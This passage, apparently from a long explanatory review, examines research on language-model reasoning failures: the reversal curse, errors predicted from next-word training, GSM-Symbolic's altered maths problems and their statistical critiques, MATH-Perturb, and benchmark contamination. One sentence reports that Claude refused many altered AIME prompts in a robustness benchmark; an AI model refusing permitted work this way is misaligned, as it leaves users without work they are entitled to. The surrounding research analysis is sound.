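These remedies all train the model to predict A from B in some form. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, showed that an ordinary next-word model can sometimes manage without that. They made up 100 married couples and fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on three kinds of question:

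- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

No training question asked for the wife of Bob, but the model answered such questions correctly about half the time. After training on the husbands alone, it almost never did. The second question nearly reveals the answer, but the model still had to connect "Alice's husband" with Bob. The method is also fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single token and about 10% when each name was three tokens, and changing one training setting moved accuracy between 12% and 55%. Still, the result refutes the claim that next-word models can never learn a reversal without training on it.

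### The same facts as multiple-choice questions

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned several models on the invented celebrities and tested them with open and multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The scores for open questions measure how many words of the correct answer appeared in the reply. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which had four choices, would score 25%.

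| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | the name | 94% | 72% |
| Name first | the description | 3% | 78% |
| Description first | the name | 5% | 28% |
| Description first | the description | 86% | 31% |

When the model had learned facts with the name first, it could hardly ever produce a name from a description, but it usually picked the right name from a list. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the model understood that the name and the description belonged to the same person. The same result would also be expected if the model stored each fact in only one direction, from name to description. Given a list of names, it can recall the description for each and choose the name whose description matches.

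For description-first facts, the model usually gave the right name when asked directly, but did little better than guessing when that name was one of four choices. When Lin and colleagues asked models to write down the fact they were using, the models nearly always began with a name. That doesn't work for a model that learned only to get from descriptions to names. One model, asked to match a symphony with its composer, confidently stated that a different person on the list had written it.

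The choice of test therefore matters as much here as it did for the auxiliary factors discussed earlier. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions would conclude that the model had learned almost nothing from the description-first texts, even though it could answer most direct questions about them.

### Storage, symmetry and reasoning

People have used the reversal curse to argue that models store facts in one direction, that they cannot infer symmetry, and that they do not reason. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

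One-way storage is the best-supported explanation. It accounts for the original zeros, and changing what the model has to predict makes the failure disappear or return. Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the internal states of models that had learned to answer in both directions. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish these pairs from certain other pairs of facts. The models seemed to have stored the two directions separately, though the models were small and the method could have missed a more complicated connection. The finding is compatible with the theory of Jeon and colleagues, in which the link from B to A doesn't depend on word order but is still separate from the link from A to B.

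Even the smallest GPT-3 model reversed nearly all the facts in its prompt, so the general claim that models can't infer symmetry is false. There is good evidence for a narrower claim, that models rarely apply symmetry to new facts they learn through ordinary next-word training. In one of Coda-Forno and colleagues' datasets, the training text gave 19,800 facts in both directions and 200 in only one. A model trained to predict the next word still got almost none of the 200 reversals right.

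The experiments provide very little evidence about whether models reason. To answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", a system first has to retrieve something about her. If it can't retrieve anything from her name, it will fail however well it reasons, just as a clever person can't easily use a paper phone book to find out whose number they have. A system that reasons and one that doesn't would both fail, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. When the fact was in the prompt, the models didn't need to retrieve it, and they succeeded. One-way storage predicts this pattern, while Marcus's reading would lead us to expect failure in both tests.

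The curse is still a weakness. Golovneva and colleagues point out that many facts appear rarely, and so perhaps in only one order, even in a training set drawn from the whole internet. A user who asks about such a fact in the other order may get a wrong answer, whatever the cause.

The Tom Cruise question is no longer a useful test. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, part of an online course, tells students that newer models probably answer it correctly and asks them to consider when the study came out. The study made the example famous, so later training data probably contain the answer in both directions. A new test would need obscure people whose names appear together in only one order, and a model without web search. The experiments from 2026 used small models or models of a different type, so they don't show how often today's leading chatbots fail.

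### Backward recall in people

People also find some memories harder to recall backwards. Most can recite the alphabet much faster from A to Z than from Z to A. In a 1995 study that Berglund and colleagues cite, Li and Lewandowsky had people memorize material and recall it in both directions. Changing how the material looked and where it appeared affected backward recall but not forward recall. Researchers have taken this as a sign that the two directions depend on different mechanisms, not that people can't reason.

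The comparison is limited because reciting a list backwards is a different task from reversing a single fact, and people usually do it less well than reciting forwards but don't fail completely. Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as the one in their models. A closer comparison would be to teach people names and descriptions in one order and test them in both.

Song lyrics are closer to the human experiments. Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which line follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there" in the US national anthem, and it answered correctly. When they gave it the following line and asked which line comes before it, it answered incorrectly. Many people would have to sing the verse from the start to find out. A model could do the same by writing out the verse before answering, so failing to answer immediately doesn't show that it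 can't find the line.

### Errors predicted from the training objective

The best case for learning from failures comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. They began with the task that language models are trained to do, predicting the next word of internet text, and worked out which errors that training should produce. "Autoregression" is the technical name for this kind of prediction. They made three predictions:

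- Models should do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones.
- They should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text.
- They should also do better when the input is a probable piece of text, but this effect should be smaller.

The second prediction is surprising for a task such as decoding a cipher, which has only one right answer. McCoy and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

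P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. A perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a fit of zero, so it doesn't matter how common those answers are. An imperfect decoder might give the right but rare word a fit of 0.6 and a wrong word 0.4. If the wrong word is five times as common, it scores higher, with a product of 0.4 × 5 = 2 against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the right word.

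"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable. The models were also better at counting to 100 than to many smaller but less common numbers, such as 59.

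The errors were often of the expected kind. Given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded in a rarer cipher, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent English but has little to do with the message.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models can't do them. This makes the experiment less vulnerable to auxiliary factors. A clumsy prompt might lower every score, but it can't explain the difference between probable and improbable sentences if it affects both equally. They also tested spelling, since a model might not know which letters a token contains, and both models spelled more than 99% of the test words correctly.

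The same experiment also shows that GPT-4 could sometimes decode the letters, because it got 13% of the improbable sentences right. These were strings of shuffled words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", which nobody could guess. A system that only produced plausible text would get essentially none of them right.

### The predictions meet a reasoning model

A year later, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version. This tested the theory more cleanly than the original tests had, because the predictions were published before o1 came out.

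The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared when o1 took the original tests. GPT-4 had been much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, but o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Some of the difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

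The probability of the answer still affected o1's performance. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It did better on probable answers in all four tasks that tested this, and tended to use fewer tokens to reach them. If probability made no difference, each task would have an even chance of favoring probable answers, and all four would do so only one time in 16. The large gap on the cipher makes coincidence even less likely.

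McCoy and colleagues say that both the improvement and the remaining errors fit their approach, since o1 had been trained to reason and probably also to predict text. That is reasonable, but the approach is little help in predicting the size of an effect. It predicted which sentences would be harder for o1, but not that accuracy on rare acronyms would reach 99.9%. Anyone who had used the 2023 scores to forecast what later models could do would have been badly wrong about those acronyms.

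### Searching for failures and predicting them

If a critic tries hundreds of questions and posts one wrong answer, the post is weak evidence of how often the model fails. It also doesn't indicate why the model failed.

A prediction like McCoy and colleagues' is more informative because it could have been wrong. They had to say beforehand which of two similar groups of questions would be harder, and they would have been wrong if the model had decoded every sentence equally well. They compare their method to analysing the factory that made a box instead of the box itself. Unlike a list of wrong answers, their theory also applies to questions nobody has tried yet.

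Searching for failures is still useful. An engineer who wants to fix a product, or a security team looking for weaknesses, needs examples of failure even without a theory. A search can also lead to an explanation. Berglund and colleagues came across the reversal curse while working on another project, so nobody had predicted the original failure. Support for the explanation came later, when two of its implications proved correct. Lv and colleagues removed the failure by changing the training objective, and Coda-Forno and colleagues brought it back by never requiring the model to predict the first item.

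## Maths problems with changed numbers and added clauses

Perturbed test items, such as known problems with new numbers, are meant to detect models that recite stored answers, so a drop in score seems to measure memorization.

That holds only if the altered problems are as hard as the originals. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share m of the original problems and solves any other problem with probability c. Its scores would be:

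score on the originals = m + (1 − m) × c

score on the altered problems = c

If m is 40% and c is 80%, the model gets 88% of the originals right and 80% of the altered problems. The fall is only 8 points because the model could have worked out most of the memorized answers anyway.

A second model has memorized nothing and needs three calculations for each problem. If larger numbers raise its chance of an error in each calculation from 4% to 7%, its score falls from 0.96^3, or about 88%, to 0.93^3, or about 80%. Both models produce the same pair of scores, so a tester cannot tell them apart from the scores alone.

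*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that many researchers alter existing benchmarks without making the problems significantly harder. They usually intend this but don't always achieve it, so an unchanged score is easier to interpret than a lower one. If a model does just as well on altered problems that are at least as hard, stored answers can't explain its success, though it may still have memorized the steps for that type of problem.

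### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. The researchers gave each number a range and added conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. A program then filled in every template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 problems. The researchers tested 25 models, from open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

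The table gives some of the scores, in percent. The last column comes from a separate test with an irrelevant clause.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
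| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, scored 7.9 points lower on problems with new names and numbers, but GPT-4o's score barely fell. Scores also varied between sets of 100 problems, and Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened the problems with clauses that do affect the answer. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes, for a total of $31. A further price cut after 25 minutes lowers the total to $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 then lowers it to $18. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-9B scored 79.1% without extra clauses, 68.1% with one and 41.8% with two. o1-preview scored 95.4% with one extra clause and 94.0% with two.

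Arithmetic errors can't explain the drop to 41.8%. The researchers checked the calculations that Gemma2-9B wrote out for the longest problems, and 97.1% were correct. Even if each problem took eight calculations, that accuracy would allow a score of about 79%. The small models were much worse at longer problems, but this is weak evidence of memorization, because the longer problems were meant to be harder.

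Mirzadeh and colleagues mention that GSM8K problems may have leaked into the training data, but the main explanation they suggest is that models match each problem to similar ones from training. They hypothesize that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning."

### Five small kiwis

The most famous example comes from GSM-NoOp, the test that adds irrelevant clauses. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." Size doesn't affect the count, so Oliver has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

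In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The bill is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

Every model did much worse on problems with an added clause. Phi-3-mini scored about 66 points lower than on the full GSM8K, the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 65%". Eight worked examples of the same problem without the extra clause did not restore the scores of the main models tested, although a few weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them.

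People still attribute the largest drop to the wrong test. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, attributes drops of more than 60% to inserted clauses or changed values. In the original results, no model lost more than 24.4 points when names and numbers were changed, and the median loss was 5.9 points.

### How much of the fall was chance

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, asked how much scores should vary by chance. If a model gets each of 100 questions right with probability p, independently, the variance of its score is 100 × p × (1 − p). For GPT-4o, with p at about 0.95, that gives:

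variance = 100 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75

standard deviation = √4.75 ≈ 2.2 points

GPT-4o's scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 1.87 points, slightly less than expected from chance alone. For Gemma2-9B, the expected figure is 4.1 points and the observed one was 3.0. The observed spread can be smaller than expected because problems differ in difficulty. A model that always solves 90 of the 100 templates and solves the other ten half the time averages 95%, but only those ten add variation, so the standard deviation is 1.6 points.

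Chance also explains why scores varied more on the longer problems, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of pattern matching. The product p × (1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, is largest at 50%, so scores spread out as accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%.

Ivanova and colleagues tested whether the change in each model's average score was statistically significant, which by the usual standard means that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered problems, and one did significantly better. Gemma2-9B's 7.9-point fall was not significant. Its standard error is large, about 4.1 points, because the original score comes from only 100 problems. The fall is therefore about 1.9 standard errors, just under the usual threshold of 1.96.

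Even so, most of the models' scores moved in the same direction. Ivanova and colleagues compared seven models from different families as a group and found weak evidence of a real decline. They found slightly weaker evidence in a second set of seven.

Ivanova and colleagues also questioned whether the new problems were equally hard. Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template is based on a problem in which a child has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. The template allows only totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it can never generate the original problem. Using separate addition tests, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original. That gap of 4.5 points is about three-quarters as large as the model's 5.9-point fall on the benchmark.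 For Llama3-8B the gap was only 0.8 points. Both estimates come from a single template, so they show that larger numbers could matter but don't establish how much they did.

### The authors' answer

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their original test, which found a significant drop for most models. The test compares the 50 scores on altered problems with the original score as if that score were exact. This makes Gemma2-9B's drop about 19 standard errors instead of 1.9. The test is reasonable if the question is only whether the model did better on those 100 particular problems. But it understates the uncertainty about what altering a problem does in general, because the original numbers might have been unusually easy by chance.

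The two groups also disagree about what reasoning is. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone who understands a problem will solve it every time, whatever names it contains. On this view, chance should play almost no part, and a model that solves a problem but fails the same problem with different names has not understood it. They accept that people also make mistakes, but believe these are extremely rare on simple problems. They concede that their results would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

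Their standard is a fair test of perfect reliability, and the models failed it. Using it to test whether a model has a method assumes that a model with a method would almost never slip. Giving people the same 50 sets of problems would show whether that assumption is reasonable.

### Twenty models, several causes

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Eight of the 20 did significantly worse on the altered problems. Testing 20 models would produce one false positive on average even if altering the problems had no effect. After a correction for this, only phi-2's fall, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

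A fall that is not statistically significant may still be real. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the altered problems, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 original problems, a significance test can easily miss a real difference of that size in a single model. But every model was tested on the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have easy numbers, all the models would tend to score lower on the altered problems.

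Długosz and colleagues found that the altered problems contained larger numbers. The cumulative distributions of the numbers in the two sets differ by up to 12 percentage points, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the overall range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, the fall was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models.

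The repeat also exposed what looks like a copying error in the original results. For each of five models, Mirzadeh and colleagues' table gives identical scores on the altered problems to the base version and the version trained further to follow instructions. Gemma2-9B is one of the five. In the new tests, its base version fell from 69.0% to 61.1%, which was significant before the correction, while its instruction-tuned version fell from 86.0% to 82.6%, which was not.

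To look for causes, Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the prompts for the eight models. The results differed from model to model:

- When phi-2 wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, its large fall disappeared. With one program format it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the altered problems.
- The smallest Gemma model stopped falling when the worked examples listed the known quantities before the solution, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to which object.
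- Llama-3-8B often gave empty answers in unfamiliar formats, which suggests that the format itself was getting in its way.
- The base version of Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, fell only with the original prompt. Large numbers did not explain the fall, and Długosz and colleagues conclude that these two relied on patterns from their training data.

Phi-2 is the clearest case, because removing the suspected auxiliary factor restored its performance. The explanation for the last two models is plausible but less certain. With a more structured prompt, the base version of Gemma2-9B scored 72.0% on the originals and 71.2% on the altered problems. It could evidently solve many altered problems it had failed before, so sensitivity to the prompt may explain part of what looked like memorization. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They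 also tested no closed models and none released after the original study.

For a more recent model, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, lost 1.3 points on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems when it reasoned step by step.

### Are the added clauses really irrelevant?

The statistical critics accept that models do worse on problems with added clauses. Ivanova and colleagues found the drop statistically significant for all 25 models and called it the most interesting result for the debate about reasoning. But Apple never released those problems, so outsiders can't check whether every added clause was as irrelevant to the answer as the one about small kiwis.

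In an independent re-test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote distracting clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and approved only 117. One approved clause described a discount that applied only to purchases larger than the one in the question. A rejected clause said that officials had later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could well change the total.

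On the unfiltered problems, the models lost about as much accuracy as in 2024. On the 117 approved problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. The testers used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple paper came out, so progress since 2024 can't explain why it ignored these clauses. GPT-4o seems to have used the added information mainly when that information might have mattered.

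The re-test has serious limits:

- A language model wrote the clauses, and they may differ from Apple's.
- Claude Opus 4.6 also judged them and approved 36%, against GPT-5.5's 12%, so the two judges often disagreed. The losses were close to zero with either selection.
- With only 117 problems, the test could easily miss a real loss of a few points, though not one of 30.
- Filtering with a language model may remove exactly the clauses that fool language models. If a judge makes the same mistake as the model under test, it will call a harmless clause relevant, and the problem will drop out.

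The defence of the models in the re-test is that people rarely mention a detail in a maths problem unless they want the solver to use it. That may explain why a model subtracts the small kiwis, but the literal question has only one right answer. Human judges and a group of people solving the same problems would help to distinguish a reasonable guess about the questioner's intentions from a mistake.

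*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) describes a method that needs no judges. Its program fixes the steps of the solution before adding the distracting quantities, so these quantities cannot affect the answer.

### Inside a model that takes the bait

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt the added-clause test with clauses that a person selected from a model's suggestions. They also wrote a neutral version of each clause, with the same numbers but less likely to distract. Then they examined how Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, processed the problems.

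Qu and Gomes identified four stages, in which the model drops the details of the story, chooses the operations, inserts the numbers and calculates the result. To find where the distracting clause caused the error, they took pairs of problems in which the model had succeeded with the neutral clause and failed with the distracting one. They copied the model's internal representation of the neutral version into its processing of the distracting version. Copying it before layer 22 almost completely removed the effect of the distraction, but by layer 36 copying it made hardly any difference. The model chooses the operations between those layers, so it went wrong at that stage.

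Qu and Gomes then doubled the output of 134 attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text. This corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere in the network. When they switched off 297 heads involved in this stage, the model solved only 2% of the problems it had previously got right.

They conclude that the distraction corrupts one stage rather than causing a general breakdown in reasoning. The evidence for this is good, but choosing the operations is arguably the main piece of reasoning in a word problem, so the fault is not minor. The experiment also cannot show whether the model misunderstood the clause or took it as an intended part of the question, because either could make it choose a different operation.

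### Other models and languages

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant sentences to the 100 problems that Apple had used. A language model first checked that the sentences were irrelevant. The table compares accuracy on the original problems with a score that gives more weight to heavily altered problems.

| Model | Original problems | Irrelevant sentences added |
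|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% |

The two strongest models were barely affected, while GPT-4o-mini lost about 21 points. Phi4-mini did worst on the original problems but lost nothing, so weakness alone doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's drop.

Golsefid also wrote questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out the problem. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini did so only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated an answer. A model that treats every question as sensible might also treat every detail in it as relevant, which would help explain the kiwi result. Treating questions as sensible is often helpful in ordinary use, but it makes the models poor at detecting bad ones.

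Models that cope with irrelevant details in English do not always do so in other languages. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy on problems in Bangla when testers added two irrelevant details. In *DAGGER* (2026), which is about languages with little training text, models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points when distracting clauses were added. These models still did substantially better than ordinary models, one of which lost 40.7 points.

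### Harder problems and memorized methods

Changing the numbers leaves the solution steps the same, so a model that has memorized the steps can still pass. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that can catch this, built from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark based on American high-school competitions. Annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two versions of each problem. The original method still solves the simple version, while the hard version looks similar but needs a different method.

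| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The simple changes barely affected the two reasoning models, but MetaMath-13B lost most of its score. The design allows an unusually good check on whether the changes made the problems harder in general, because some problems came from MATH's training set and the rest from its test set. MetaMath-13B fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.8%, on the test problems. Memorization explains this difference much better than a general increase in difficulty, which should have lowered the model's score on both sets.

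Huang and colleagues say that the hard changes differ in difficulty, so a fall of about 16 points for o1-mini does not by itself measure memorization. The wrong answers are better evidence. One original problem asks for the chance that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting next to each other, which is 1/12. The hard version chooses the three in order and requires the second to sit next to both of the others, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12. It got the right answer in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attribute 30% of its mistakes to memorization.

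They read 20 wrong answers from o1-mini in the same way and attributed eight (40%) to memorization. The figure is very rough with so few answers, but it suggests that the model sometimes applied a familiar method without checking that it fitted the problem. The hard version revealed a failure that changing only the numbers would not have revealed.

More recent models do well when only the wording changes. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested reworded versions of 130 competition problems. GPT-5's score fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, while the score of a model with about 1.8 billion parameters fell from 58.4% to 48.9%. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 kinds of textual change to problems from the AIME mathematics exam. The leading models were largely resilient, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts, while some open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Because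 these changes disrupt the text, they also test whether a model can read a scrambled problem, and a refusal doesn't show whether Claude could have solved it.

Leading models still fail on some altered problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples from olympiad-style problems, but they don't show how often such failures happen.

### What survives, and for which models

Changing the numbers in maths problems lowered the scores of some small open models from 2024. The case is strongest for phi-2, whose trouble was mostly with arithmetic. Two others, Mathstral-7B and the base version of Gemma2-9B, probably relied partly on learned patterns. GPT-4o's score did not fall in the original study.

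The added clauses lowered the score of every model Apple tested, but it is no longer clear what that means for the strongest ones. GPT-4o ignored clauses that another model had judged irrelevant, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same in English. GPT-4o-mini was vulnerable to irrelevant sentences, and so were some newer models in Bangla. There is also fairly good evidence that reasoning models of o1-mini's generation sometimes apply a memorized method to the wrong problem. More recent tests mostly changed the wording or layout, so they don't show whether the newest models still do this.

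None of these results shows that language models cannot reason. Even the small model in Apple's best-known comparison solved 79% of the problems with new numbers, which it could not have done by reciting the old answers. Treating its 8-point fall as evidence of its real ability, while looking for some other explanation for the 79%, holds its successes to a stricter standard than its failures.

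## Contamination and the cases where it explained the success

Altering test items is an indirect way to look for memorized answers, because scores can also fall if the new items are harder. Using more direct methods, researchers have found that high scores came partly from contamination in several well-known cases.

### How test items get into training data

Developers can accidentally collect published test items from the web. Braun (2026) adds in *Excess Separability* that a model may learn from a paraphrase of an item, its source document, or a later discussion of the benchmark, and that each raises scores to a different degree.

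Developers can also train on test items without knowing it when they use text that other models wrote. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) searched a training set that GPT-3.5 had generated and found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python programming problems.

People use the word "contamination" for at least three different things:

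- In an exact leak, the training data contain the test item word for word.
- In a rephrased leak, they contain the same item in other words or another language.
- In benchmark-targeted training, which many people call "benchmaxxing", the developer trains on material made to resemble the benchmark, such as thousands of similar problems, but uses none of its actual items.

Benchmark-targeted training is not contamination in the sense used here. It may teach a real skill, as practice papers do for a student, though the score can overstate how well that skill carries over to other tests. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) prefer a broader definition in *ConStat*, which covers any score higher than the model's results on similar tests would predict, whatever the cause. That suits a buyer who only wants to know whether a score is inflated. It is less useful for finding out what happened, because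 it also covers scores from developers who never trained on anything like the test but kept whichever version of their model scored best on it.

### Training on reworded questions

Yang and colleagues tested how much training on rephrased test questions can raise a model's benchmark score. They had a language model reword every item in a benchmark, checked that a standard text search no longer matched the new version to the old one, trained small models on the reworded items, and tested them on the originals. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day", which became "produce 16 eggs each day" in the reworded version.

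| Model | Test | Before | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time, so a much smaller model had outscored it after training on altered versions of the test problems. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions and answer choices also raised Llama 2 13B's score on the English test to 80.9%.

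These figures are close to a worst case. The researchers trained the models on the test items and little else, repeating the items 16 times in the MMLU experiment. A reworded question that appears once among trillions of tokens would probably have a much smaller effect. But the experiment does show that searching the training data for exact copies of the test items, a common defence of a score, is not enough to make the score trustworthy.

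### What each detection method can prove

| Method | What the tester needs | What a positive result supports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for overlapping text | The training data | The item's text was in the data | Rewordings and translations |
| Completing an item from its first half | The model | The model has probably seen the item | Rephrased leaks |
| Freshly written replicas | New items of equal difficulty | The score does not carry over to new items | Leaks that barely changed the score |
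| Reciting items absent from the prompt | The model, free to keep writing | The model trained on those items | Leaked items it doesn't recite |

A text search is simple but depends on an arbitrary threshold. OpenAI used 13 consecutive words when checking GPT-3 and 50 characters when checking GPT-4. A text search can also match questions that are different. Yang and colleagues cite two algebra questions about different theorems that share answer choices such as "True, True" and "False, False". Their own tool finds the training texts closest in meaning to each test item and asks a strong model whether they are the same question. Outsiders can rarely use either method because they lack the training data.

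Testers who can't see a model's training data can give it the first half of a test question and check whether it writes the second half. Yang and colleagues warn that neither result is conclusive, because a model may complete a predictable question it has never seen, and a model trained on a reworded version won't reproduce the original.

A related approach measures the probability a model assigns to the whole text, on the theory that text seen in training should get a higher probability. Braun reports that Duan and colleagues found such measures barely better than chance at separating seen from unseen texts when both come from the same source. Some earlier studies had reported better results by comparing old texts with new ones, but Das and colleagues showed that a program could often tell those apart by topic and style without using the model.

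Oren and colleagues found a sounder variant. If a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in random orders, it was almost certainly trained on the published file. This test can't detect items that leaked one at a time or were paraphrased. Braun tried to detect contamination from a model's internal activity instead, but the results were inconclusive even for models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose.

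Freshly written replicas of a test show whether a model's score carries over to new questions, which is more useful to know than whether the model has seen the originals. As with altered maths problems, however, the new test may be harder. Dekoninck and colleagues correct for this by giving both tests to a group of reference models. Suppose reference models that score 60% on the new test typically score 37% on the original. A model that scores 60% on the new test but 72% on the original is then 35 points above its expected score on the original. In a trial on deliberately contaminated models, the method detected 98% of those whose gains did not extend to new items. It will tend to miss cases if the reference models are themselves contaminated.

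Even a model that has memorized test items may not use them to answer, as Magar and Schwartz found in work that Braun cites.

### Old and new contest problems

One of the first widely discussed cases came in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The programmer Horace He tried it on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Its training data mostly ended in September 2021.

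Twenty problems is a small sample, but GPT-4 solved all ten of the old ones and none of the ten recent ones. If it had been equally likely to solve either kind and had solved ten in total, all ten would have been old about once in 185,000 tries. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but they would have had to be much harder to explain this difference. Contamination was therefore a good explanation of GPT-4's success on the old problems. The comparison can't show whether the model had stored particular solutions or had only learned the kinds of problem common in older contests, and it isn't evidence about what later models could do.

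Yang and colleagues recommend contests like Codeforces as one-time exams, because the problems are new on the day.

### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made a new version of GSM8K called GSM1k. Scale AI had people read example problems and write about 1,000 new ones of similar difficulty. It published only 50 of them to keep the rest out of training data.

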